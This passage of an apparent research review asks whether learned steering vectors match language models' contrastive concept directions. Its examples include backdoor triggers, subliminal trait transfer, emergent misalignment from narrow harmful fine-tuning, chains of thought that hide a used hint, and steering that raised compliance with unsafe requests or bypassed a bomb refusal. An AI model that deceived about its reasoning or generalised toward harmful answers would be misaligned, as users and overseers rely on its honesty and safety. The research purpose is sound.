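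One explanation is that the vector redirects attention by shifting the last token's query. If the trigger's key aligns with that shift, the last token attends more to the trigger, and the information it receives from there can make a risky answer more likely. Wang and colleagues tested this by copying the last token's queries from the unsteered model into the steered one. When they did this in every layer, the trigger stopped working. They consider the evidence preliminary. If the explanation is right, this vector has more to do with finding the trigger than with risk, even though every training example was about risky and safe choices.

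### Replacing other fine-tunes with constants

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the comparison on two more tasks. One was writing insecure code, with a Qwen model of 32 billion parameters. The other was a word game in which a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters tries to make its partner say a target word, either "ring" or "spring". They measured how often the fine-tuned model could describe its own trained behaviour:

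| Intervention | Insecure code | Word game, "ring" | Word game, "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-1 LoRA | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Vector extracted from the LoRA | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Vector trained directly | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The extracted vectors are weaker evidence here than in the earlier study, because Bozoukov and colleagues used a rank-1 LoRA on a single down-projection. This LoRA always adds the same direction, scaled by a varying multiplier, so comparing it with an extracted vector tests only the effect of that variation, which is evidently small. The directly trained vectors are stronger evidence because they match the LoRA without being derived from it.

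In a second experiment with the Qwen model, the cosine similarities between the vectors for risky decisions and those for insecure code ranged from −0.27 to 0.19, and each vector had little effect on the other task. The experiment therefore showed no sign of a general direction for self-awareness. A simpler explanation is that each vector pushes the model toward its own subject, and a model pushed toward "insecure" also uses that word when asked about its code.

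*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* is the largest comparison of this kind, covering eight public image and video generators that others had improved by reinforcement learning. It trains constant vectors on each original model to imitate the improved model's outputs, without using the reward. The vectors recover 90.0% to 96.3% of the gain in reward on the six image models, and 89.8% and 111.9% on the two video models. Two of the eight improved models were full fine-tunes rather than LoRAs, so the result does not depend on low rank. Each model gets a set of vectors spread over all its blocks, rather than a single vector.

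The same researchers also tried a shortcut, averaging the difference in activations between the fine-tuned model and the original. On the image models, this recovered between 12% and 79% of the gain. The averaged vectors had nearly the right direction but were too short for a reward based on human preferences, and they had the wrong direction for rendering text. When the researchers removed the trained vectors' components along the averaged ones, the remainder kept 96% of the gain. Averaging a fine-tune's effect on activations can therefore fail to find a constant vector that reproduces the gain, even when one exists.

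### Number sequences that carry a vector

In all these cases, nobody knows in advance which vector training should find. Subliminal learning allows a stricter test. In the standard version, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a teacher model is told that it loves cats and then writes sequences of random numbers. The student starts as a copy of the same model without that instruction. After training on the numbers, it tends to name the cat as its favourite animal.

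Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, defined one vector for the teacher and one for the student. Let h be the original model's activation, h′ the trained student's, and x a prompt asking for numbers:

v_teacher = average of h(cat instruction, x) − h(neutral instruction, x)

v_student = average of h′(neutral instruction, x) − h(neutral instruction, x)

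The cosine between an ordinary contrastive direction and the average vector that fine-tuning added rose steadily over the first 1,000 training steps. It stayed near 0.1 for a control student trained on numbers from a neutral teacher.

The two vectors also account for much of the behaviour. Qwen2.5-7B students named the cat 67.7% of the time, against 2.0% for the original model. Adding v_student to the original model raised its rate considerably, and resetting the student's component along v_student to its original value removed more than half of the effect. When Blank and colleagues removed v_teacher from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, the preference hardly transferred. For Qwen, adding v_student fell short of the LoRA's full effect, so they do not claim that the vector explains everything.

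Whether a trait transfers to the student depends on whether its vector can steer the original model. Across 16 animals, how often v_teacher made the original model name the animal had a correlation of 0.75 with how often the student named it after training. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, neither steering nor training had an effect.

### Students also absorb random vectors

Blank and colleagues then replaced the instruction with a vector added to the teacher's activations. The vector was either a contrastive direction for a trait such as happiness or speaking like a pirate, a random vector, or a randomly chosen feature from a sparse autoencoder. When the students were trained with LoRA, their average shift reached a cosine above 0.5 with the teacher's vector within 1,000 steps, even for random vectors. The students also became better at predicting the steered teacher's numbers.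 But a trait appeared in a student's ordinary text only when steering with the teacher's vector could produce it.

Full fine-tuning gave weaker and less consistent results, with cosines above 0.3 for all the traits tested. Even at a cosine of 0.5, only 25% of the squared length of the student's average change lies along the teacher's vector, so most of the change could lie in other directions.

There is a simple reason why a student should absorb any vector at all. Let u be a constant added to the student's stream, and let F be a matrix that measures how strongly the output probabilities respond to small shifts in each direction (the Fisher information, averaged over prompts). If the teacher is the same model steered by αv, then for small shifts the student's expected loss is, up to a constant,

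½ (u − αv)ᵀ F (u − αv)

At u = 0 the loss falls fastest in the direction αFv, whose dot product with v is αvᵀFv. This is never negative, and it is zero only if the outputs do not respond to v. So the first step of training moves the student toward v whether or not v means anything. The derivation is only a guide, because the experiments used strong steering and trained LoRAs rather than constants. It fits the small but consistent component of the gradient that Blank and colleagues measured along v_teacher, and the failure of transfer between different models, where the student's outputs respond to other directions. Qwen students trained on numbers from a cat-loving OLMo model named the cat 1.2% of the time, which is below Qwen's starting rate.

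Finding a vector inside a fine-tuned model is not evidence that the vector is a concept, because a student can also absorb a random vector. Such a student shows a consistent shift in its activations, and that shift goes with a lower loss and matches a known reference vector, just as it does in a student that has absorbed the pirate vector. The two students differ in how they write about things other than numbers.

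This also means the hypothesis of Wang and colleagues cannot hold for fine-tuning in general, because training can install a direction the model had no use for. The random vector was in the data only because researchers had put it there, and data written by people would contain no such trace. But developers often train one model on the outputs of another, and if both started from the same weights, the student may pick up quirks of the teacher's activations along with anything meaningful.

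In one version of their experiment in *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) used gradient descent to train the teacher's vector to make the model produce a target such as "owl" or "Barack Obama is the CEO of Apple". They steered the teacher with this vector while it wrote numbers, then froze the original model and trained a new vector on only those numbers. The new vector had a high cosine similarity with the teacher's, and at a suitable strength it made the model repeat the sentence about Obama.

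This result differs from the five runs on the functions task, where vectors trained on identical data disagreed, probably because of how the data were produced. Here, a teacher steered by one particular vector wrote the numbers, so that vector reproduces their distribution exactly and no other vector can achieve a lower expected loss. In the functions task, the outputs of 3x + 2 did not come from a steered copy of Gemma, and any vector that leads to the right answers fits them. Consistent with this explanation, Morgulis and Hewitt could not recover a vector when the teacher's bias came from an instruction. Their result shows that training can find a specific vector accurately, but accurate recovery does not make the vector a concept, since the model is unlikely to have had a direction for Obama running Apple.

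### Where one vector is not enough

Calling the change "constant" also overstates the case for some of these students, whose learned preference depends mostly on the LoRA's effect at one word. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained students with Qwen's default system prompt, which begins by naming the model, and then switched the LoRA on and off at individual tokens. Leaving it on only at the word "Qwen" kept most of the preference, while leaving it on everywhere else nearly eliminated the preference. In one set of runs at rank 32, students named the wolf 50.4% of the time with the default prompt and 12.9% with an empty one, against 8.9% for the original model.

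At ranks below 64, a single direction in the LoRA's weights was still enough to produce most of the effect. But the LoRA added the useful signal mainly at familiar tokens, a pattern that a bias cannot fully reproduce. The account also does not extend to every network. Subliminal learning also occurs in small image classifiers, but when Blank and colleagues trained only the biases of such a classifier, the student's accuracy stayed near 10%, the level expected from random guessing.

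Nief and colleagues also concluded that subliminal learning depends on LoRA, because it was strongest at intermediate ranks and absent under full fine-tuning. Later work has weakened that claim. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that when the learning rate is tuned separately for each rank, transfer of the trait falls steadily as the rank rises. Morgulis and Hewitt obtained transfer under full fine-tuning with their steered teachers, and *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports some transfer in fully fine-tuned students that generate images. Low rank seems to favour the single-vector solution without being necessary for it.

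### Narrow and general misalignment

The way a vector's effects spread may be better evidence about concepts than the fact that a model can absorb the vector. The best-studied case is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one kind of harmful material, such as code with security holes, starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) found it in every model they tested, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They extracted contrastive directions for misalignment from models trained on insecure code, bad medical advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports, and the cosine similarities between these directions were above 0.8. Removing the direction from one dataset also made models trained on the others behave well again. According to the ICLR 2026 version, experts in a pre-registered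 survey had failed to predict this spread.

The training data contain only bad medical advice, so a model could in principle learn to give bad advice only on medical questions. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, a research update by Soligo and Turner, reports that such a model was hard to obtain. After training on 6,000 examples, the model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not confine the misalignment to medicine. When bad advice made up a sixth of the data, the model still became generally misaligned. Soligo and Turner had to reduce that share to a twelfth to eliminate general misalignment, and the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

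What worked was an explicit penalty. For a vector v, the training loss became

L(v) = L_medical(v) + λ · KL(v)

where the first term is the ordinary loss on the bad medical advice. KL(v) is the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, here those of the steered and the original model on questions from other subjects. With a large λ, the narrow models gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. With a smaller λ, some models looked narrow but became generally misaligned when the researchers scaled up the learned parameters, so the general solution had been there all along at low strength.

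Soligo and Turner trained narrow and general versions of a steering vector, a rank-1 LoRA and a rank-32 LoRA, all at layer 24 of 48. A single vector can be narrow, which is notable because the later layers have to restrict its effect to medicine, much as in the backdoor task.

They then compared the versions in three ways. For efficiency, they rescaled each solution to a range of norms and measured the loss on the medical data. The narrow solutions typically needed a larger norm to reach their best loss, and even that was higher than the best loss of the general solution. For stability, they rotated each solution x partly toward a random perpendicular direction y,

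x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy

and the loss rose faster for the narrow solutions at every noise level ε. Finally, they took trained narrow solutions, removed the KL penalty and continued training on the same medical data. Both the vectors and the LoRAs drifted back to general misalignment.

### Why a preference for the general solution points to a concept

The vector fitted to the medical data also leads the model to make sexist remarks and assert that AI is superior to people, though nothing in that data rewards either. These side effects form a recognisable pattern, which is the same when the training data are about code or sports. If bad medical answers and bad political answers depended on unrelated directions at layer 24, nothing in the medical training would push the vector along the political direction, and its side effects on other subjects should look arbitrary. The information about which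 behaviours belong together must therefore come from the frozen layers.

The efficiency result fits the same account, because a vector's gradient comes entirely from the later layers. If those layers already contain circuits that turn a small shift along one direction into many kinds of harmful answers, a small vector in that direction lowers the medical loss a lot. A narrow solution has to use the same response but cancel it outside medicine. Soligo and colleagues also found that, for a given norm, the general solution changes the model's predictions on pretraining text more than the narrow one does, as one would expect if the model uses the general direction widely.

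However, that finding may only show that the later layers are unusually sensitive to the general solution's direction. The general solution had about twice the KL divergence of the narrow one, even on medical questions. A direction with a large effect need not encode a concept, so the coherence of the side effects is better evidence of a concept than their size.

Two other studies connect the spread to what the model learned before fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could predict how aligned a model's answers to particular questions would be after narrow fine-tuning, using only its activations on those questions beforehand. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) controlled the pretraining data of a small model in an artificial setting. As the share of "misaligned" examples in pretraining rose, the spread from narrow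 fine-tuning on a hard task, measured relative to the effect on the task itself, rose from about 0.20 to about 0.37. This is the closest to direct evidence that the general solution relies on something learned earlier, though a small synthetic model is very different from Qwen.

### Objections to the inference

In the discussion of the update by Soligo and Turner, several people argued that the preference needs no special concept of misalignment. A narrow model has to distinguish medical questions from others, and it can never be certain. One commenter gave the example of jaw pain, which could be medical or dental. A model that is 95% sure has to hedge, because the training loss heavily penalises confident mistakes. A model that always gives bad advice doesn't need to hedge, so it reaches a lower loss even on purely medical data. Another participant doubted that this matters much, since language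 models recognise medical questions easily and could treat doubtful cases as medical without also praising Hitler.

The hedging argument explains why training would favor an unconditional rule over a conditional one, but not why that rule covers politics and sexism as well as bad advice. For the rule to extend that far, the model must already represent these things as related. Another commenter made this point by asking why "be misaligned" is a vector in the model at all.

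A second criticism is that the narrow solution's higher medical loss is weak evidence by itself, because the extra penalty used in training would be expected to raise that loss. The drift back to general misalignment is stronger evidence because it happened after the penalty was removed, but it shows only that training on medical data does not settle on the narrow solution.

Others attributed the breadth partly to the dataset. GPT-4o wrote the bad advice under a short instruction to be subtly misaligned, and a model may learn the attitude behind that instruction more easily than a rule about medicine. But to apply an attitude learned from medical examples to politics, the model also needs some general representation of it. This objection is therefore mostly about what the concept is, and the concept may be closer to a type of character than to harm in general.

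Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that their measures have little theoretical basis, that they have not used them to predict how a new fine-tune will generalise, and that they ran no pretraining experiments. The misalignment they study may also be less stable than their results suggest. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved examples at first seemed to correct misaligned models almost immediately, but the effect depended largely on differences in response length. The same paper finds only limited evidence for stable internal signatures of misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reason for the broad generalisation as still contested.

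Even if the inference is sound, it concerns the later layers more than the vector. Broad and coherent generalisation is good evidence that those layers use a common mechanism to produce different harmful answers, and that the learned vector activates it. But the vector could activate that mechanism without pointing along the direction that is active when the unsteered model reads or writes something harmful.

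## How closely learned vectors match contrastive directions

The most direct way to test whether a learned vector points along the model's own direction for a concept is to build a contrastive direction for the same concept at the same layer and compute the cosine between the two. Researchers who have done this mostly report low values, some no larger than chance. These values are weaker evidence for the fine-tuning description than they appear, because averaging and gradient descent measure different properties of a network, so the cosine can be low even when both calculations are accurate, and because contrastive directions also have faults.

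### Why the two directions can differ

A mean difference records how activations move when a property varies, whereas a gradient records what the later layers respond to. Two dimensions are enough to see the consequence. Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates, and the mean activation moves by v = (10, 1) when the property is present. Suppose also that the later layers read only the second coordinate, so that the output is y = h₂. The first coordinate is then in the null space of this readout, and changing it has no effect. The gradient of y is g = (0, 1) everywhere, so a vector trained from zero to raise y grows along g. The cosine between the two directions is

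cos(v, g) = (10·0 + 1·1) / (√101 · 1) ≈ 0.10

Adding either v or g raises the output by 1, but 99% of v's squared length lies along a coordinate that has no effect on the later layers.

The two vectors differ in efficiency, since v is about ten times as long as g. In any number of dimensions, a small addition v changes the output by

gᵀv = ‖g‖ ‖v‖ cos(v, g)

The contrastive direction therefore has cos(v, g) times the effect of a gradient direction of the same length. With a cosine of 0.04, it would have to be 25 times as long to have the same effect. This is approximate for real networks, because the gradient changes as the activations move and training takes many steps.

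The cosine also depends on the scale of each coordinate. Dividing the first coordinate by 10 throughout the example leaves the network's output unchanged, but the mean difference becomes (1, 1) while the gradient stays (0, 1), so the cosine rises to 0.71. In a real model, training sets the scale of each direction, and a direction with large activations doesn't necessarily matter more to the later layers. The causal inner product of Park and colleagues is meant for this kind of comparison, but the studies below all use the ordinary cosine.

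### Four ways to build a faithfulness vector

The clearest comparison is in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (July 2026), which tests whether steering can make a model admit that it has seen a hint. The researchers gave Gemma-3 4B, Qwen-3.5 9B and Gemma-3 12B multiple-choice questions from the BBH, GPQA and MMLU benchmarks, with a hint that pointed to a wrong option. The hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, an answer in the question's metadata, a piece of grading code, or a tip obtained through unauthorised access. A chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer) counted as faithful if it mentioned the hint.

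For each setting they built four vectors:

- Contrastive: the mean activation over the model's own responses that mentioned the cue, minus the mean over those that did not.
- Synthetic: the same subtraction, but with responses filled in from templates.
- Cue-specific learned: a vector trained for at most 20 steps to make responses that mention the given cue more likely.
- Generic learned: a vector trained in the same way toward one fixed response, in which the model resolves to consider the hints in the problem. This response names no particular cue.

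They scaled every vector to length 5 and added it at each generated token. To choose the layer, they trained a linear probe at every layer to predict whether the model would mention the cue, and used the layer whose probe did best on test data.

Steering worked reliably only on the largest model, Gemma-3 12B. With the professor cue on MMLU, the contrastive vector raised the share of its responses that mentioned the cue from 0.62 to 0.89. The model chose the cued answer about as often as before (0.35, up from 0.32), but the share of those choices made without mentioning the cue fell from 0.31 to 0.05. All four vectors had similar effects on MMLU, between +0.24 and +0.28. The contrastive vector's effect was smaller on BBH (+0.10) and GPQA (+0.06). Gemma-3 4B hardly changed on any benchmark, and Qwen changed slightly, only on GPQA.

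The researchers also computed the cosines between the four vectors for the professor cue on GPQA:

| Pair of vectors | Gemma-3 4B | Qwen-3.5 9B | Gemma-3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive and synthetic | 0.26 | −0.01 | 0.80 |
| Contrastive and cue-specific learned | −0.03 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Contrastive and generic learned | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| Synthetic and cue-specific learned | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
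| Synthetic and generic learned | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| The two learned vectors | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.43 |

The twelve cosines between learned and averaged vectors are all at most 0.04 in absolute value, with a root mean square of 0.021. Random vectors in these models would give a root mean square of 0.016 to 0.020, so the table shows no sign that the two kinds are related. The learned vectors resemble each other somewhat, perhaps because the researchers trained both on the same prompts. On Qwen, however, the two averaged vectors are also perpendicular to each other, even though both come from subtracting responses that ignore the cue from responses that mention it.

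### Do the equal effects and the low cosines belong together?

The researchers conclude that similar behaviour does not imply a shared direction, but their evidence for the similar behaviour and for the low cosines comes from different experiments. The large effects are on MMLU, where they steered Gemma-3 12B at layer 10, and the cosines are for the GPQA vectors at layer 15. On GPQA the contrastive vector's effect was +0.06 ± 0.09, so it may have had no effect. Under steering, 22% of responses started mentioning the cue and 16% stopped. If two vectors both do very little, we can't tell from their similar results whether different directions can produce the same behaviour.

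Despite the gap between the two experiments, the learned and contrastive vectors for MMLU probably have equal effects and low cosines with each other, although the published cosines do not establish this. Learned and averaged vectors were perpendicular in all three models, at layers 3, 9 and 15, and it would be surprising if layer 10 of Gemma-3 12B were different. The contrastive vectors for GPQA and MMLU also have a cosine of 0.78 with each other.

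A more serious problem is that the effect hardly seems to depend on the vector. As the vector's length tripled from 2.5 to 7.5, the effect on MMLU was +0.28, +0.26 and +0.28. The data used to build the vector mattered little too. When the researchers applied contrastive vectors from one benchmark to another, the effects had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the target benchmark's own vector (somewhat inflated by shared baseline runs), but only 0.22 with the vector's effect on the benchmark it came from. The BBH vector also worked on MMLU, although its cosine with the MMLU vector is just 0.04.

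The equal effects at equal length also conflict with the two-dimensional case, where a contrastive direction with a cosine of 0.03 to the gradient would have about 3% of the learned vector's effect. The effect may have little to do with direction, since it is the same for four constructions, several training sets and a threefold range of lengths. Alternatively, later layers could respond equally strongly to two perpendicular directions. Random vectors of length 5 would test whether direction matters, but the study reports no such control. If they also raised the share by about 0.26, the learned and contrastive vectors would produce the same behaviour without either encoding it.

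It is therefore plausible that the learned and averaged vectors produce the same behaviour in this model despite pointing in different directions, but this evidence for it is weak. The evidence that the two vectors are unrelated is much stronger, since it does not depend on the size of the effects.

### The same result for writing style

A newer comparison, in *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026), has the same pattern and a similar weakness. Popp, Liu and colleagues wanted Qwen3-4B to write abstracts in a given scientist's style. Their contrastive vector was the mean activation on three of the scientist's abstracts minus the mean on neutral abstracts that the model had written for the same papers. To produce the learned vectors, they trained a network that reads the three abstracts and outputs a steering vector for each layer. They passed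 gradients back through the frozen language model, again training to make the real abstracts more likely.

Popp and colleagues found that the contrastive and learned vectors were nearly orthogonal, with average cosines of −0.03, −0.05 and −0.04 at layers 18, 19 and 20. A classifier attributed 34.5% of the abstracts to the right author with contrastive steering and 35.0% with learned steering, compared with 31.0% without steering and 53.2% for the authors' real abstracts. The two methods differed by one abstract out of 203, and steering added only seven or eight correct attributions. They acknowledge that they did not separate an author's style from a general shift toward human writing.

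Their more useful finding is that the learned vectors are spread over many more entries than the contrastive ones. For each vector, they divided the sum of the absolute entries by the Euclidean length. If a vector is spread evenly over k entries and is zero elsewhere, this ratio is √k, so its square is a rough count of the entries that matter. Out of 2,560 entries, this count was 300 to 380 for the contrastive vectors and about 1,600 for the learned vectors, which is typical of a random vector. The unsteered activations were even more concentrated, at about 140. This fits the two-dimensional case well. A few coordinates of the activations are very large, and a mean difference keeps some of that imbalance, but there is no reason to expect a gradient to be larger in a coordinate merely because the activations are large there.

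Cheng and colleagues report cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42 among contrastive and learned vectors for refusal. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on out-of-context reasoning, the learned vectors had very low cosine similarity with the naive ones.

### Directions that detect a concept and suppress it

All these comparisons judge the learned vector by how well it matches the contrastive direction. A contrastive direction detects its concept almost by construction, but it doesn't necessarily follow that adding the direction promotes the concept.

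In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) found many contrastive directions for which that assumption fails. They computed mean differences in the outputs of single attention heads, in three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and for five concepts (corrigibility, wealth-seeking, myopia, refusal and truthfulness). They kept only directions that detected their concept with an AUC of at least 0.85, or 0.8 for truthfulness. The AUC is the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it, so 0.5 is chance. Then they steered with each direction separately at more than 40 strengths, positive and negative, and discarded strengths that spoiled the model's answers.

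In each of the 15 combinations of model and concept, they selected three directions with the reverse of the expected effect. Adding more of any of these directions made the model's answers show less of the concept. One direction for wealth-seeking in Qwen detected the concept with an AUC of 0.97, but the wealth-seeking score fell steadily as the direction's strength increased. The effect is reversed on average over the whole test set, not just on occasional prompts, and subtracting the direction promotes the concept.

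A small change to the two-dimensional case reproduces this. If the mean difference is (10, −1) instead of (10, 1), it detects the property just as well, because nearly all of the separation is in the first coordinate, but adding it lowers the output by 1. An unsteered model could still express the concept normally if other heads raise the output by more than this one lowers it. This is only a possible explanation. Torop and colleagues found that adding an inverted direction makes later heads' outputs look as though the concept were absent, even before the model generates a token. A score based on this effect distinguished 45 inverted directions from 45 ordinary ones with an AUC of 0.91.

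Torop and colleagues picked these 45 directions as the strongest cases, so they show that inversion happens but not how often. Indirect evidence suggests it is fairly common. Inference-Time Intervention, an established steering method, adds contrastive directions at the attention heads that detect a concept best. When Torop and colleagues reversed the directions that their score indicated were inverted, the method's results improved in 27 of 30 experiments.

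None of these vectors was learned, but a vector trained to promote the concept at one of these heads could easily have a negative cosine with the contrastive direction. In that case, the learned vector would promote the concept and the contrastive direction would not.

### Mixtures of topics

A contrastive direction can also contain several concepts at once, because two sets of examples rarely differ in only one respect. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) examined two such directions in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The first was the mean activation on answers to biomedical questions minus the mean on answers to general instructions. The second was the mean on unsafe answers minus the mean on safe ones. To separate the concepts in each direction, they matched similar activations from the two sets, subtracted them pair by pair, and trained a sparse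 autoencoder with only 16 features on the differences.

They then steered 128 unrelated prompts and had a language model name the concept that steering introduced into each response. At layer 20 of Qwen, the biomedical direction introduced scientific studies in some answers, immune signalling or mouse models in others, and in one group the fuel consumption of heavy traffic. Individual features were more consistent. One mostly introduced cell signalling, another medical treatment, and a third specific diseases. The researchers measured consistency as the average similarity between the concepts named for different prompts. The features averaged higher than the contrastive direction in seven of eight settings, for example 0.329 against 0.205 at this layer. Part of the advantage comes from a filter that kept only features with a clear and distinct effect.

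The exception was the unsafe direction at layer 13 of Qwen, which scored 0.504 against an average of 0.438 for its features. It was an exception because it was almost entirely about cyberattacks. The direction was consistent, but it captured a much narrower concept than the two datasets were supposed to isolate.

Mixing can also make a direction work against itself. One would expect adding the unsafe direction to make a model comply with harmful requests, but in three of four settings the compliance score stayed the same or fell. Hiramatsu and colleagues found features inside the direction that made the model call a request illegal or withhold the details. They removed one such feature r, scaled to length 1, by subtracting its share of the direction:

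v′ = v − (vᵀr) r

The compliance score then rose from 0.057 to 0.352 at layer 13 of Qwen and from 0.014 to 0.084 at layer 15 of Llama. It changed little at the deeper layer of each model.

These directions are all contrastive, and a contrastive direction that mixes several parts would have a lower cosine with a learned vector. If the direction is the sum of k perpendicular parts of equal length, and the learned vector matches only one of them, the cosine is 1/√k. Four parts would give a cosine of 0.5, but a cosine of 0.04 would require 625 parts, so mixing alone is unlikely to explain the values in the faithfulness and style studies.

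### Prompt wording

Even for one behaviour, researchers have to decide how to phrase the examples and where to read the activations. Braun's 2025 master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared seven kinds of prompt on 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. Some prompts already contained the answer token, as in Panickssery and colleagues' work, while others stopped just before it. Some began with an instruction to show the behaviour, some with five worked examples, and some with both.

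Cosine similarities between contrastive vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, depending on which two kinds of prompt produced them. The highest values were for prompts that differed only slightly. Braun suggests that many of the values are low because the model is computing what comes next at the answer token, but is still computing the answer just before it. Too little data is not the main cause, since with an instruction and no answer token, vectors built from only ten pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the full-data vector for most behaviours.

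The seven kinds of vector steered about equally well on average, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. But they did not always succeed on the same questions, and for some pairs of prompt types the effects on individual questions were negatively correlated. Vectors with the same average effect can therefore affect individual questions differently, which is another reason to be cautious about the equal effects in the faithfulness study.

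The thesis also measures how well a contrastive vector represents its own training pairs. For the behaviours that were easiest to steer, the individual difference vectors were about twice as long as their average vector, and for the hardest they were more than four times as long. The components of the differences along the average vector have a mean equal to that vector's length. So if every difference is M times as long as the average vector, their mean cosine with it is 1/M, which is about 0.5 for the easiest behaviours and below 0.25 for the hardest. There is little reason to expect a learned vector to match a contrastive direction closely when the examples that define the direction do not.

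Braun calls steering vectors a "learned bias", but he computed all of his by averaging. The cosines of 0.10 to 0.42 between learned and contrastive vectors for refusal fall within the range he found among contrastive vectors, so they are little evidence that learned vectors differ from contrastive ones more than contrastive ones differ from each other.

### Comparison with natural changes in activations

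If a steering vector restores the state the model enters when it uses a concept, a push of the natural size should be enough. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tests this with function vectors, which are neither learned by gradient descent nor, strictly, mean differences. To make one, researchers give the model prompts with several worked examples of a task, find the attention heads that contribute most to solving it, average each head's output at the last token, and add up the averages.

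Shih and colleagues had a Qwen model change verbs from present to past tense and a Llama model translate English words into Spanish. For each prompt with correct examples, they made a second with the same words but mismatched pairs, such as "dog" with the Spanish for "cat". The natural change is the difference between the model's activations on the two prompts, at the last token in the chosen layer. Its median length was 2.74 in Qwen and 0.78 in Llama. The function vectors that worked best were 77 and 26 times as long, at 210.8 and 20.2.

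The following table gives each effect as a fraction of the improvement from copying the last token's activations from the correct prompt into the mismatched one, at the chosen layer and every later layer.

| Change at the chosen layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector at its usual length | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector at the natural length | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| The activation from the correct prompt itself | 0.014 | −0.015 |

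At its natural length, the vector had almost no effect. The real activation from the correct prompt worked no better, so this layer and token apparently did not contain a complete "translate" state to restore. The information may be at other tokens, or later layers may assemble it.

The researchers also tried other directions at the function vector's full length, including an average of the natural changes, which is a true contrastive direction. In Llama, none of these scored above 0.085. In Qwen, the average natural change, the natural change for the individual prompt and the function vector of a different task all scored between 0.612 and 0.665, higher than the correct function vector, while a random direction scored 0.175. At this length, Qwen's later layers evidently respond to many structured directions, so success with one of them is poor evidence that the model uses it to change tense.

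Shih and colleagues chose these two settings because steering worked well there. Other steering vectors are much closer to natural size. Adding a contrastive vector at strength 1 moves the average activation by exactly the natural mean difference, and Popp and colleagues used a strength of 0.875, though they obtained only a small effect.

A contrastive edit of natural size can also work well. In another experiment, Shih and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. The state included a bit that depended on the order of the moves. They took mean differences between activations for the bit's two values, reduced them to 16 directions, and used these to flip the bit internally without changing the written token. In two versions of the task, the model computed the next state from the edited value 80% and 91% of the time, compared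 with about 2% for edits of the same rank in random directions. When the researchers changed the upcoming move, the predicted next state changed accordingly, so the edit had changed the state the model computed from, not just its answer. But the model had been trained to write and use this state, which makes a clean result more likely than for a concept such as honesty.

The researchers had already identified a direction that the same model's later layers use, which is rare. In the first version of the task, a function vector produced the intended next state on 64.3% of new examples, not far below the 80% for the direct edit. But the vector's median cosine with that edit was 0.254, and at most 13.4% of its squared length lay in the 16 directions.

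### What a low cosine shows

A cosine near zero shows that training did not recover the contrastive direction. This counts against the simplest form of the concept reading, in which a single direction describes both how activations differ when the concept is present and what the later layers respond to. It also means that researchers cannot assume a vector trained to steer toward a concept will detect it. Gradient descent can recover a particular direction accurately, as Morgulis and Hewitt found when their data came from a model steered along that direction, so a general failure of the method does not explain the low values.

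A learned vector can have a low cosine with the mean difference and still be related to the concept. In the two-dimensional case, the learned direction (0, 1) is the only one that the later layers use, and its cosine with the mean difference is 0.10. How well it detects the concept depends on how much activations scatter along it, which the cosine does not measure. The two means are 1 apart in the second coordinate. If activations scatter around them with a standard deviation of 0.2, the means are five standard deviations apart and the learned vector is an excellent detector. If the standard deviation is 5, it is nearly useless as a detector.

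Values near zero have two possible explanations. Most of the contrastive direction may lie in directions that don't affect the later layers, as in the example, and the learned vector may then be the better guide to what the model uses. Or most of the learned vector may lie in directions where ordinary activations hardly vary, in which case it pushes the model into states that no prompt would produce. To tell these apart, researchers would have to project unsteered activations onto the learned vector and check whether the projections separate examples with the concept from examples without it.

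## Many different vectors that produce the same behaviour

Wang and colleagues trained a steering vector five times on a single Python function, and the five results were not close to each other. If steering only worked along the one direction a model uses for a concept, all five would have ended near that direction. A 2024 search found more than 800 vectors that make a small chat model write code, each perpendicular to all the others. They can't all point along the model's own direction for code, but each could contain a little of it, up to a limit set by their being perpendicular.

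### A search for perpendicular coding vectors

In *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, Jacob G-W (2024) ran the search on Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat. The model's residual stream has 2,048 dimensions, so it can hold at most 2,048 mutually orthogonal (perpendicular) vectors.

The starting vector came from the method in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, which has no target behaviour. It had a norm of 7, was added at layer 8, and was trained by gradient descent to change layer 16 as much as possible. It happened to make the model answer in Python. The model would normally refuse when asked how to build a bomb, but with this vector it wrote a class named Bomb with attributes such as a name and a description.

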